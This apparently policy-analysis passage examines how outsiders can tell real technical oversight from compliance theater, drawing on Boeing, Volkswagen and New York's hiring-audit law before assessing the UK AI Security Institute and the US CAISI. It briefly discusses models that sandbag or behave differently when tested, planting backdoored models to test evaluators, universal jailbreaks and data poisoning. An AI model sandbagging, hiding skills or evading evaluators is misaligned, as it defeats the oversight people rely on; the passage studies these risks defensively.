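A single measurement isn't enough to tell whether an agency's practice is catching up with its rules or has stalled. Suppose two agencies both score 90 for their rules and 50 for their practice. If the first scored 30 for practice five years ago and the second scored 50, the first is probably at an early stage and the second is probably stuck.

Another sign is how a government responds to a known gap between its rules and its practice. A government trying to fix the practice will change staffing, incentives or the rules that don't fit, whereas passing another law raises the formal score and widens the gap. Improvement should also spread over time from the central office that wrote the rules to the people who use them every day. If only the central office improves, the reform has reached few people beyond those who deal with donors.

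By these standards, Uganda's fight against corruption looks more like a permanent substitute. Uganda already had several anti-corruption laws in 2005, and it later added a code of conduct, an Anti-Corruption Act and a law to protect whistleblowers. U4 Anti-Corruption Helpdesk's *Uganda* (2018) again described relatively strong laws and weak implementation. Transparency International Defence & Security's *GDI 2025 Uganda Country Brief* (2026) found the same problem in parliament's oversight of the army, where a committee regularly questions defense officials but extensive secrecy limits what it can examine.

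These assessments used different methods, so they can't show exactly how the gap has changed, but it has clearly not closed. Uganda has a transparency law, yet *East Africa’s accountability problem* (Akankwatsa, 2026) reports that only 25 percent of requests for information between 2018 and 2025 got any response. Only 14 percent of applicants received the information.

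## How can an outsider tell real technical oversight from compliance theater?

The letters Chong and colleagues sent to invented addresses were a good test of post offices because the researchers knew a working one would return them. Outsiders seldom know what an AI oversight body should have found, so they can't tell from a reassuring report whether the model is safe or the staff missed something.

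Compliance theater is activity that satisfies a procedure without revealing or reducing the risk that the procedure is meant to address. Like decoupling, it can happen without anyone being dishonest, so the best evidence comes from cases where someone rechecked the overseers' work and found what they had missed. This happened with an American aircraft, diesel cars, and the software that New York employers use to screen job applicants.

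### How procedures become symbolic

Compliance theater often starts with a vague law. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, summarizing a 1992 article by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, explains that the American Civil Rights Act prohibited employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination. Employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. Many wrote an equal-opportunity policy, opened an office to run it and set up a grievance procedure.

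Edelman called these symbolic structures because they signaled respect for the law whether or not they changed who got hired, though some did change it. A grievance procedure can lead to real remedies or to nothing, and an outsider can't tell which from an organization chart.

In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) examined how courts treated these structures. A judge can establish more easily whether an employer had a policy against discrimination than whether it discriminated. Judges increasingly accepted the policy as evidence of fair treatment, which Edelman called deference to symbolic compliance. Employers' own idea of compliance thus became part of what the law meant in practice. The same could happen in AI oversight if developers write their own safety policies and officials check only that the policies exist.

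Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, observed that auditors can't watch everything in a large organization, so they mostly check its internal controls and the records these produce. According to LSE's summary of his research, auditing grew because of a shift from direct government toward regulatory bodies and self-control within organizations. Managers introduced numerical measures of performance partly so that auditors could check them. A hospital might then put its effort into whatever leaves a record, because an auditor can't give it credit for anything else.

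In a later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power asks why auditing keeps growing although so many people criticize it. Part of his answer is that keeping an audit trail changes the people who keep it, as well as producing accounts that an auditor can check. In *There is no such thing as audit society*, Maltby disputes Power's larger thesis but acknowledges how widely his terms have spread. Even if Power is wrong about society as a whole, a single inspector can still end up checking paperwork instead of the thing it describes.

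### An aircraft that met the rules

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor sent a false reading to flight control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017.

The FAA authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to do some of the compliance checks on its behalf while they still work for the manufacturer. Negroni's *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max* reports from government charts that Boeing's share of the certification plans grew from a third to nearly 90 percent in three years.

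*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces how information about the MCAS software failed to reach the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA at the company knew about the test, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result.

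In 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives agreed. According to AIN (2020), an aviation news outlet, FAA engineers did not review MCAS in detail because Boeing had presented it as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions. They concentrated on the larger engines, the landing gear and other parts they considered high-risk.

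Three years later, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Within hours of approving this change, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

Some of Boeing's representatives had raised the right questions. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single failed sensor, and one raised concerns the next year about repeated activation. These concerns stayed inside the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

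The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. For MCAS, certification was compliance theater, although much of the FAA's other work was real and its overall safety record had been excellent. Outsiders could learn little from that record about whether the agency would notice a danger that a manufacturer had reasons to play down.

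More expertise would not have been enough, because FAA managers sometimes overruled the experts they had. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a dispute over lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787, in which managers sided with the company against the agency's specialists. The committee's staff called the pattern regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator had come to serve the industry it regulates. They were writing for one party in Congress, but their account is consistent with an internal FAA survey, in which 49 percent of the employees who responded believed that nobody would address safety concerns.

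### Cars that passed in the laboratory

Regulators tested diesel cars, but carmakers knew exactly what the tests would be. A technician drove the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a standard sequence of speeds, while instruments measured its exhaust.

In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on ordinary American roads. American emissions limits were stricter than Europe's, so the group hoped to show Europeans that diesel cars could be clean, and was not looking for cheating.

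The engineers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them around California, and one as far as Seattle. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had passed when tested on rollers in a California regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the instruments or the driving were unlikely to have caused the Volkswagens' high readings.

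Volkswagen had written software that detected laboratory tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and switched on the full emission controls only during those tests. The company blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but California officials tested the repaired cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators made clear that they would not approve its diesel models for the next year. It had sold about 11 million cars with such software worldwide.

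The university engineers had no power to demand documents and no access to the software. They found the discrepancy because they chose their own test, but they couldn't explain it. Getting an explanation took a regulator with the authority to keep cars off the market. AI evaluators face a similar problem, since a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

### One violation or seventeen?

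New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on such software must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results and notify applicants. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

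For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and looked for audit reports and notices posted by 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (5 percent) and 13 notices (3 percent). The researchers could not tell from this how many employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them.

Suppose two firms use identical software to score applicants. The first needs an audit because it gives the score more weight than anything else, while the second is exempt because it gives the score and the interview equal weight. A job seeker who finds no audit on either website can't tell which firm is breaking the law. The researchers call this null compliance. A job seeker might also find no audit because the employer uses no such software, has never heard of the law or has hidden the report in an obscure corner of its website.

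The reports that employers did post are hard to interpret too. The auditor divides the rate at which the software selects one group by the rate for the most favored group. If the software passes 60 of every 100 men and 45 of every 100 women, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. American employment lawyers treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the posted ratios were above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but posting a low one might have invited a discrimination case under other laws.

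*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same product without either breaking a rule.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed the posted bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

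Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the violations concerned matters such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and whether companies had posted the results properly. They add that the 32 names came from researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, who had already identified these companies as having published audits. The department had therefore checked employers that were at least trying to look compliant and left out all those that posted nothing.

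The department had caught about 6 percent of the violations if all 17 potential ones were real and included the one it had found. This figure is rough because nobody has confirmed the 17, and the Comptroller's staff may have missed others. DLA Piper is a law firm and Timko and Schmidt's employer sells bias audits, so both gain if companies worry about enforcement, but their accounts of the audit agree.

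The Comptroller's staff also called the city's help line, posing as people with complaints about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. These failures matter because the department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It had received very few, which could have been mistaken for a sign that employers were following the law.

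The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it lacked the resources to do more. But under null compliance, such evidence would be missing either way. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including more consultation with the technology office. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found.

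### Seven tests

The three cases suggest seven things to look for in an oversight body. Each is hard to produce without capability, but a determined organization could fake any of them.

| Test | Good evidence | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Finds what the developer missed | A dated record of a serious flaw that the developer didn't know about and later confirmed | Announce trivial flaws, or take credit for ones the developer had disclosed |
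| Reproduces results independently | Staff repeat a developer's tests with their own methods, and outsiders repeat the staff's | Rerun the developer's script on the developer's computers |
| Detects planted faults | Staff find most of the faults that an outsider hid, with few false alarms | Plant easy faults, warn the staff, or leave out failed trials |
| Publishes unwelcome findings | Reports that embarrass a developer, a minister or the body itself, on dates fixed in advance | Use harsh words about minor or already repaired problems |
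| Changes a decision | Records from before and after a finding show that someone delayed, altered or withdrew a product because of it | Count changes that the developer had already planned |
| Keeps skilled staff | People who can design new tests stay for several generations of models and choose what to examine | Report total headcount, or employ experts and ignore them |
| Learns from its misses | A list of dangers that the body overlooked, with the change in its tests that followed each one | Admit to small misses and respond with more training |

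An outsider should use several of these tests together. The FAA's specialists noticed hazards in Boeing's designs, which might have impressed someone who asked only about findings. Asking what became of those findings would have revealed that managers had overruled some of them. The university engineers did very well at finding and publishing problems, but they could not have changed Volkswagen's decisions without a regulator.

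Independent reproduction is much more informative when the method is independent too. Volkswagen's cars would have passed the standard laboratory emissions test no matter how many honest laboratories repeated it. An AI institute that repeats a developer's evaluation with the same questions and settings can catch an arithmetic error or an invented score, but it will probably share the developer's blind spots.

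Staff retention is the easiest of the seven to misread, because experts improve oversight only if the agency uses them. In New York, the department didn't consult the technology office's experts. The FAA had experienced engineers in its Boeing office, but the Department of Transportation OIG found that they struggled to balance certification work with oversight. An outsider should therefore ask how the experts spend their time and whether a report can go out over their objections.

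An oversight body's response to a violation it missed is often the most informative sign, because it can't easily prepare that response in advance. A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests, American regulators warned carmakers to expect tests outside the standard sequence, and the EU began requiring road tests for new models in 2017. Both changes addressed the exact weakness Volkswagen had exploited.

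The FAA's response was slower and more mixed. It accepted all 14 of the watchdog's recommendations in 2021, and AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reported that the agency had addressed many of the deficiencies. But the watchdog still lists two as open. One is to update the rule on changes to existing aircraft so that it covers new technology, such as MCAS.

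A new body will fail some of these tests just because it is new. After one year, for example, it can't show that its experts stay for several. But it can begin publishing its misses right away, and an outsider can see whether it does better on the other tests over time.

### How many planted faults are enough?

If an oversight body finds nothing for a year, it may be incompetent, or the developers may have done everything right. An outsider can tell these apart by planting faults, because the outsider then knows there was something to find. The Comptroller's auditors tested the help line this way. They called with complaints that a working system would have passed to the department, so they could count how many got lost.

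A national audit office could test AI evaluators by having engineers train a model to hide a hacking skill unless a request contains a particular phrase. The office could then slip this model in among ordinary ones. It could also test whether the evaluators cross-check documents by deleting an incident from one set of a developer's records and leaving traces of it in another.

Suppose an agency detects each planted fault with probability *p*, and the faults are independent of one another. The probability that it finds all of *n* faults is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. With *p* = 0.9:

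28 faults: 0.9²⁸ = 0.052

29 faults: 0.9²⁹ = 0.047

An agency that detects 90 percent of faults would find all 29 less than 5 percent of the time, and a worse agency would do so even less often. So if an agency does find all 29, an outsider can say with 95 percent confidence that its detection rate is at least 90 percent. Aerospace engineers use the same calculation to qualify people who inspect parts for cracks.

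Smaller trials prove much less than they seem to. With the same confidence, an agency that finds ten out of ten has shown only that its detection rate is at least about 74 percent. If it finds five out of five, it has shown only that the rate is at least 55 percent.

The 29-fault trial is also harsh. An agency that detects 95 percent of faults would miss at least one of the 29 about three times in four. The outsider can allow for one miss by planting 46 faults, or for two by planting 61, but has to choose the number beforehand. Otherwise an agency that missed one could keep asking for more faults until it passed.

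Four other conditions matter at least as much as the arithmetic:

- **Variety.** If the outsider uses the same trick 29 times, the agency has in effect faced one fault, because staff who can spot it once can spot it every time.
- **Realism.** The result applies only to faults like the planted ones. An agency might find every hidden hacking skill and still overlook a model that deceives its operators.
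- **Surprise.** Staff who know that a trial is under way will look harder than usual, so the outsider should spread the faults over ordinary work.
- **Clean cases.** An agency that declared every model dangerous would find all 29 faults. The outsider needs to include sound models as well and count the false alarms.

Few AI institutes examine 29 frontier models in a year. They could plant several faults in each model, but staff who grow suspicious after finding one will look harder for the rest, so the faults would no longer be independent. It may be more practical to plant faults in smaller pieces of work, such as test records or the scoring of a single evaluation, and combine the results over two or three years. Even a trial with five faults is worth running, since an agency should know if it misses four of them.

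### Staff, money and numbers of reports

Governments usually describe their oversight bodies by headcount, budget and number of reports. These figures are poor evidence of capability, because an agency engaged in theater can reach similar ones almost as easily as a capable agency can.

Evidence is most useful to an outsider when capable agencies are much more likely to produce it than theatrical ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency is equally likely to be capable or theatrical. If 95 percent of capable agencies and 90 percent of theatrical ones publish their annual reports on time, a punctual report raises the probability that the agency is capable from 50 to only 51 percent. But if half of capable agencies and only 5 percent of theatrical ones can show that they found a serious flaw before the developer did, evidence of such a finding would raise the probability to 91 percent.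 Its absence would lower the probability only to 34 percent, because half of the capable agencies would have nothing to show either.

A count of reports can even rise because the work is getting worse, as in the early stages of a capability trap. The 32 reviews in New York also counted as activity, but outsiders learned how little the department had found only after someone else reviewed the same 32 companies.

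The city has had a similar dispute about its own use of AI. In 2026, state auditors criticized it for relying on city agencies to report which AI tools they used. A spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools, according to City & State (2026). The record could mean agencies were reporting more of their tools or had bought more software. To find out how many tools were missing, someone would have to search the systems of a few agencies.

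An outsider can learn more from much the same information by asking how many staff members have designed an evaluation that found something new, how many of them left in the past year, and how many hours went into examining each model. A budget is more informative if it separates spending on building tests from spending on running them.

### What secrecy can hide

Most of the seven tests require evidence that an oversight body may have good reason to withhold. Publishing a report on how to get a model to help with a biological weapon would be dangerous, and a developer may share more with evaluators who promise to keep its secrets. The public may therefore be unable to tell an institute that has quietly persuaded developers to fix ten serious flaws from one that has found none.

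An oversight body can show how well it performs without revealing the dangers it has found. It could publish the share of planted faults that its staff detected without describing them. It could describe a real flaw after the developer has repaired it, and give the dates when the body and the developer each learned of it. For the most sensitive work, an auditor with a security clearance could repeat randomly chosen past evaluations and publish only how often the results matched the originals. The auditor would also need technical skill, or the check would become another procedure to satisfy.

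Sealed records would help outsiders check claims about who knew what first. Staff can seal a secret report by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it when they finish, a short code that anyone can compute from the full text but that doesn't reveal the text. If they release the report two years later, outsiders can compute the code again and confirm that nobody has changed a word. But an agency could seal one report that called a model safe and another that called it dangerous, and later release whichever turned out to be right. To rule this out, the agency would have to number its sealed reports and eventually account for every one.

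An agency with good results can benefit from checks like these. If it refuses all of them, even those that only a cleared auditor would see, outsiders have some reason to suspect that its results are poor. The refusal is weak evidence, though, because security agencies often keep their successes secret too.

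## How much real capability has the UK AI Security Institute built?

The UK's AI Security Institute is the AI oversight body most likely to have real capability. It is the oldest such body, it has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, and prime ministers from both main parties have backed it. Its staff have found weaknesses that developers missed, and developers have fixed some of them. There is much less public evidence that the staff could find something a developer wanted to hide, and they would have no legal remedy if a developer shut them out.

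### Hiring at a company's speed

The institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million and Sunak's personal backing. It then had to recruit in a field where leading specialists usually start a new job about a week after applying, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. The British civil service normally has to fill its posts through fair and open competition.

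In 2024, the institute asked the commission for help with hiring. The law allows exceptions to open competition when the needs of the civil service justify them, and officials argued that the team had an urgent goal and needed skills that nobody else in government had. The commission agreed to try "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for certain types of role without open competition, as long as each candidate went through several technical and behavioral interviews. The commission monitored these appointments, raised the limit as the institute's reporting improved, and later extended the approach to other organizations.

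The institute got the hiring rule changed openly, with a regulator watching, whereas Meyer and Rowan would have expected managers to keep the standard rules on paper and quietly work around them. The open change is some evidence that the institute's leaders cared about the work itself, since an agency concerned only with appearances could have filled the same posts with less qualified people and reported the same headcount.

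According to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, technical staff get a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which is part of their ordinary pay. The institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. But it still can't match what companies pay. In June 2026 it advertised for a director at £100,000 to £162,500. The top of that range was worth roughly $220,000 at 2025 exchange rates, less than the starting pay of about $238,000 for software engineers at OpenAI that year.

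The figure for OpenAI comes from Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), which summarizes a Financial Times report on another government unit, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence. Ministers set up the incubator in November 2023, the same month as the institute, to build AI tools for the civil service, and for a time both belonged to the same department. The incubator spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the financial year 2024–25, which the department said was mainly because of recruitment delays. By June 2025 it had 46 employees, although a minister had promised 70. It paid them £67,300 on average, nearly double the civil service median.

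Some of the incubator's posts attracted nearly 250 applicants, so its trouble was probably finding the right people among them, or hiring them before someone else did. The department denied there was a problem and said recruiting the best people takes time.

The class approvals may not explain the institute's better record, because the two units also differed in other ways. The institute could offer researchers access to unreleased frontier models, which very few employers outside the AI companies can do. Some specialists would probably have accepted a slower process and lower pay in exchange for that access.

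### Staff and money in 2026

The AI Security Institute had about 200 staff by June 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to its job advertisement, *Director AISI*. The advertisement described the technical staff as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. The other staff work on policy, operations, delivery and national security.

In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement gave no timeframe. Spread over three years, the money would raise the institute's budget of very roughly $80 million a year by more than half.

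The institute funds researchers elsewhere through its Alignment Project, which has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams working on how to make AI systems behave as people intend. These grants may help the field a great deal, but they add little to what the institute's own staff can find out about a new model.

### What the testers have found

Narayan (2025), in a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, said the institute had tested over 30 models since its founding. It did all the testing in voluntary collaboration with developers. The number of models alone is little evidence of the testing's quality.

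*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by the institute's then director, gives more useful evidence. Institute staff worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test the safeguards meant to stop people from using models to make biological weapons. They found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to answer almost any question its developer trained it to refuse. Beaumont reports that this kind of work led to "concrete mitigations" but doesn't identify which flaws each company fixed or how.

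He also cites a larger number, the 62,000 vulnerabilities identified in a project with the security company Gray Swan that tested AI agents. This figure deserves some caution. Nobody could repair 62,000 flaws one at a time, and many of them were probably variations on the same few attacks.

In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. It found that models did better than specialists on some tasks in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The report gave ministers measurements that did not come from the companies selling the models.

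The AI Security Institute later measured how quickly dangerous skills spread from closed models, which stay on the developer's computers, to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a new closed model can break into a type of network that older ones couldn't, defenders may have less than half a year before anyone can download a model that does the same.

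Nobody can stop the institute from testing open models once they are public. Its staff can also study closed models after release as paying customers. Its capability here depends much more on skill and money than on developers' goodwill.

The institute has also published research in scientific journals, including a study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people, which had more than 76,000 participants. Its staff worked with Anthropic to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the text a model learns from. They found that even a tiny amount of poisoned text could affect the finished model.

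Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that Inspect, the institute's free framework for running evaluations, is used at several other national institutes and in the United States, and they suggest it could become the industry standard. Adoption by other skilled testers is good evidence of engineering ability, because a team with its own engineers has little reason to keep a tool that doesn't work.

### Testing by consent

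From the start, the institute had trouble getting access to models. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, even though they had agreed to do so at the Bletchley Park summit. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. Naming a company would only have embarrassed it, because no law required it to cooperate.

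The law had not changed two years later, when the institute lost access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models for 17 days after the White House's request. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) called the institute's work "invaluable" but said voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that developers will share models before release, disclose incidents, or act if the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than they do.

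Until recently, ministers presented this as a deliberate choice. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an April answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that the institute exists to build evidence for government decisions, while other regulators should handle most AI systems at the point of use. A hospital regulator, for example, could decide whether a diagnostic tool was safe for patients. But nobody at the point of use can do much about a model that escapes its developer's control during training.

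The institute also works closely with the companies it tests. It has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications, and it collaborates with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under broader agreements between those companies and the government. Its staff learn things that no outsider could, but they also have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because a developer that feels unfairly treated can end the arrangement.

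None of this proves regulatory capture, and the jailbreak findings suggest that the staff do look for weaknesses. MPs have worried about a similar conflict of interest at ARIA, a public agency that funds AI research. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked why Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could take a lobbying job at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA. ARIA is separate from the institute, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the two to plan research together.

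Ministers can easily alter the institute, just as companies can easily refuse it. In February 2025 the technology secretary renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), he told MPs that the new name better described what staff had always focused on, and that their work did not center on bias or freedom of speech. But the government's founding plan had included bias among the harms to test for. Narrowing the remit may have been sensible for a small staff, but a minister was able to do it with an announcement.

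The institute's leaders have also changed often. Beaumont had been director for only a few months when he wrote his review in December 2025. By June 2026 the post was open, and by September Henry de Zoete held it. That month Jade Leung, the chief technology adviser who had helped arrange the hiring exceptions, became vice-chair and took on a second role advising the prime minister's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute's careers page quotes praise from two senior scientists, Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, and lists both as "former".

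### What the 2026 reforms would change

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, has over a hundred experts but no law for them to enforce.

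The measures that Narayan announced the same day, 12 October 2026, did not give them one. According to the Cabinet Office, the government would:

- explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI-related risks, including AI systems that evade human oversight
- look at how organizations could identify and report near misses
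- have the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents
- support ways of verifying developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems

Most of these were promises to study a problem. The bill itself mainly concerns the victims of cyberattacks. It would toughen security rules for essential services, extend them to data centers and IT providers, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A hospital hit by an AI-assisted attack would have to report it, but the report would not oblige the AI's developer to let anyone examine the model.

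The clause on inspecting AI companies that the government tabled the same month would change much more. With such a power, the government could demand access that the institute now has to request. It would still need separate authority to block a release, and the MPs' November report treats access and the power to halt deployment as two gaps. In September, Narayan (2026) had told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, only that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

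Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, has given the institute more to do. At the end of November he offered its evaluations to AI companies and its expertise to other countries, and promised that it would publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The institute also has to test each new generation of models and plan for emergencies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like it to help build Britain's private AI testing industry too, but they warn against overstretching its technical staff. A hundred specialists could easily be given more work than they can yet handle, especially since the new money will arrive faster than experienced people.

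### How the directors' letter became public

On 29 November 2026, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were highly uncertain about this.

The next day, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he read two passages of the letter aloud and promised to release the rest that afternoon. His office said he had asked the institute to publish it. The letter appeared on the government's website the same day (AI Security Institute, 2026), and also on the institute's own site under the title *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

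The directors therefore did not publish a warning against the government's wishes. Burnham had decided in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, and the letter supported his case. The timing suggests the directors may have written it for publication. The letter still shows that the institute's advice can reach the prime minister and influence what he does within a day. A letter criticizing one of his policies would better test the institute's independence.

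### The institute against the seven tests

Based on public evidence, the institute passes the first of the seven tests for telling technical oversight from compliance theater and partly passes three others. It has not yet shown that it can pass the remaining three.

The institute passes the test of finding what developers missed. Its staff jailbroke models from OpenAI and Anthropic, even though both companies had safeguards in place and strong reasons to make them work. Dated records of each flaw would strengthen the evidence.

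The institute partly meets the standard of independent reproduction. Its staff design many of their own tests, and anyone can inspect the software that runs them. An auditor with a security clearance could repeat the most important evaluations, but other outsiders can't because they don't have the unreleased models or the sensitive questions about weapons.

To pass the test of planted faults, the institute would have to publish how many it detects. Beaumont mentions experiments on detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging is the right problem to work on because it resembles what Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory. But he gives no detection rate or number of false alarms, so we can't tell from his review whether the methods work.

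The institute has published some unwelcome findings, including evidence that dangerous skills are spreading faster, which is awkward for a government that wants people to adopt AI. It has been less forthcoming about individual companies, and in 2024 MPs had to ask for the names of those that had refused access. Its accountability to Parliament has also been uneven. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the institute took almost two months to respond to a request to meet his committee and then offered a date when MPs were away. The institute did give evidence on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

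The institute earns another partial pass on whether its findings change decisions. Developers have strengthened safeguards after its tests, which reduces real risks, but neither Beaumont's review nor the 2026 advertisement mentions a developer that delayed or withdrew a model because of the institute. A developer's willingness to fix a jailbreak is weak evidence that it would postpone a release, which usually costs much more.

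Hiring a hundred specialists was an achievement, but the institute's capability depends on whether they stay. The law allows hiring exceptions for a fixed period, which may cause some turnover. The changes in leadership are a bad sign, though an institute can lose its directors and keep the people who design its tests. The institute could settle the question by publishing how many of its test designers leave each year.

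The evidence is weakest on whether the institute learns from its mistakes. Beaumont's review lists ten achievements but no dangers that the institute missed. An end-of-year review is unlikely to include failures, but there must have been some after testing more than 30 models. Publishing a list of them, with the change that followed each one, would take little effort and require no new law.

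## What has happened to the US government's AI testing center?

The American center still tests frontier models, but it stopped publishing results in June 2026 on orders from the Trump administration. It has had no permanent director since July, and its tests seem to have had little influence on the government's most drastic AI decision of the year. President Trump has also put security agencies in charge of using classified tests to judge how well new models can hack. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the government has lost capability or moved it where the public can't see it.

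### Three names for one center

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI later gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for telling the public about the tests. The institute's freedom to publish therefore always depended on the administration.

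Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI the day he returned to office in January 2025. Later that year his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that this shifted the emphasis from safety toward standards and innovation. By October 2026 the center had become CAISSI, whose last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

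Politicians changed the center's name more than its work, which is almost the reverse of isomorphic mimicry. The center has always belonged to the standards agency NIST, depended on developers' consent and lacked the power to stop a release. In mid-2026, two people familiar with the center told the news site Transformer that it was still testing models and doing research as it had under Biden. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reports that many people think the center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on getting models to behave as people intend.

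### What the center could do on a small budget

The center's best-known public work includes two evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published in September 2025 and May 2026. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd credits the center with finding significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models and showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones.

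These reports are reasonable evidence of the center's skill. DeepSeek's models are open, so the center's staff didn't need permission to test them, and other researchers could download the same models and check the findings. But criticism of a Chinese rival was welcome in Washington, so the reports can't show whether the center would publish findings that an American developer or the president disliked.

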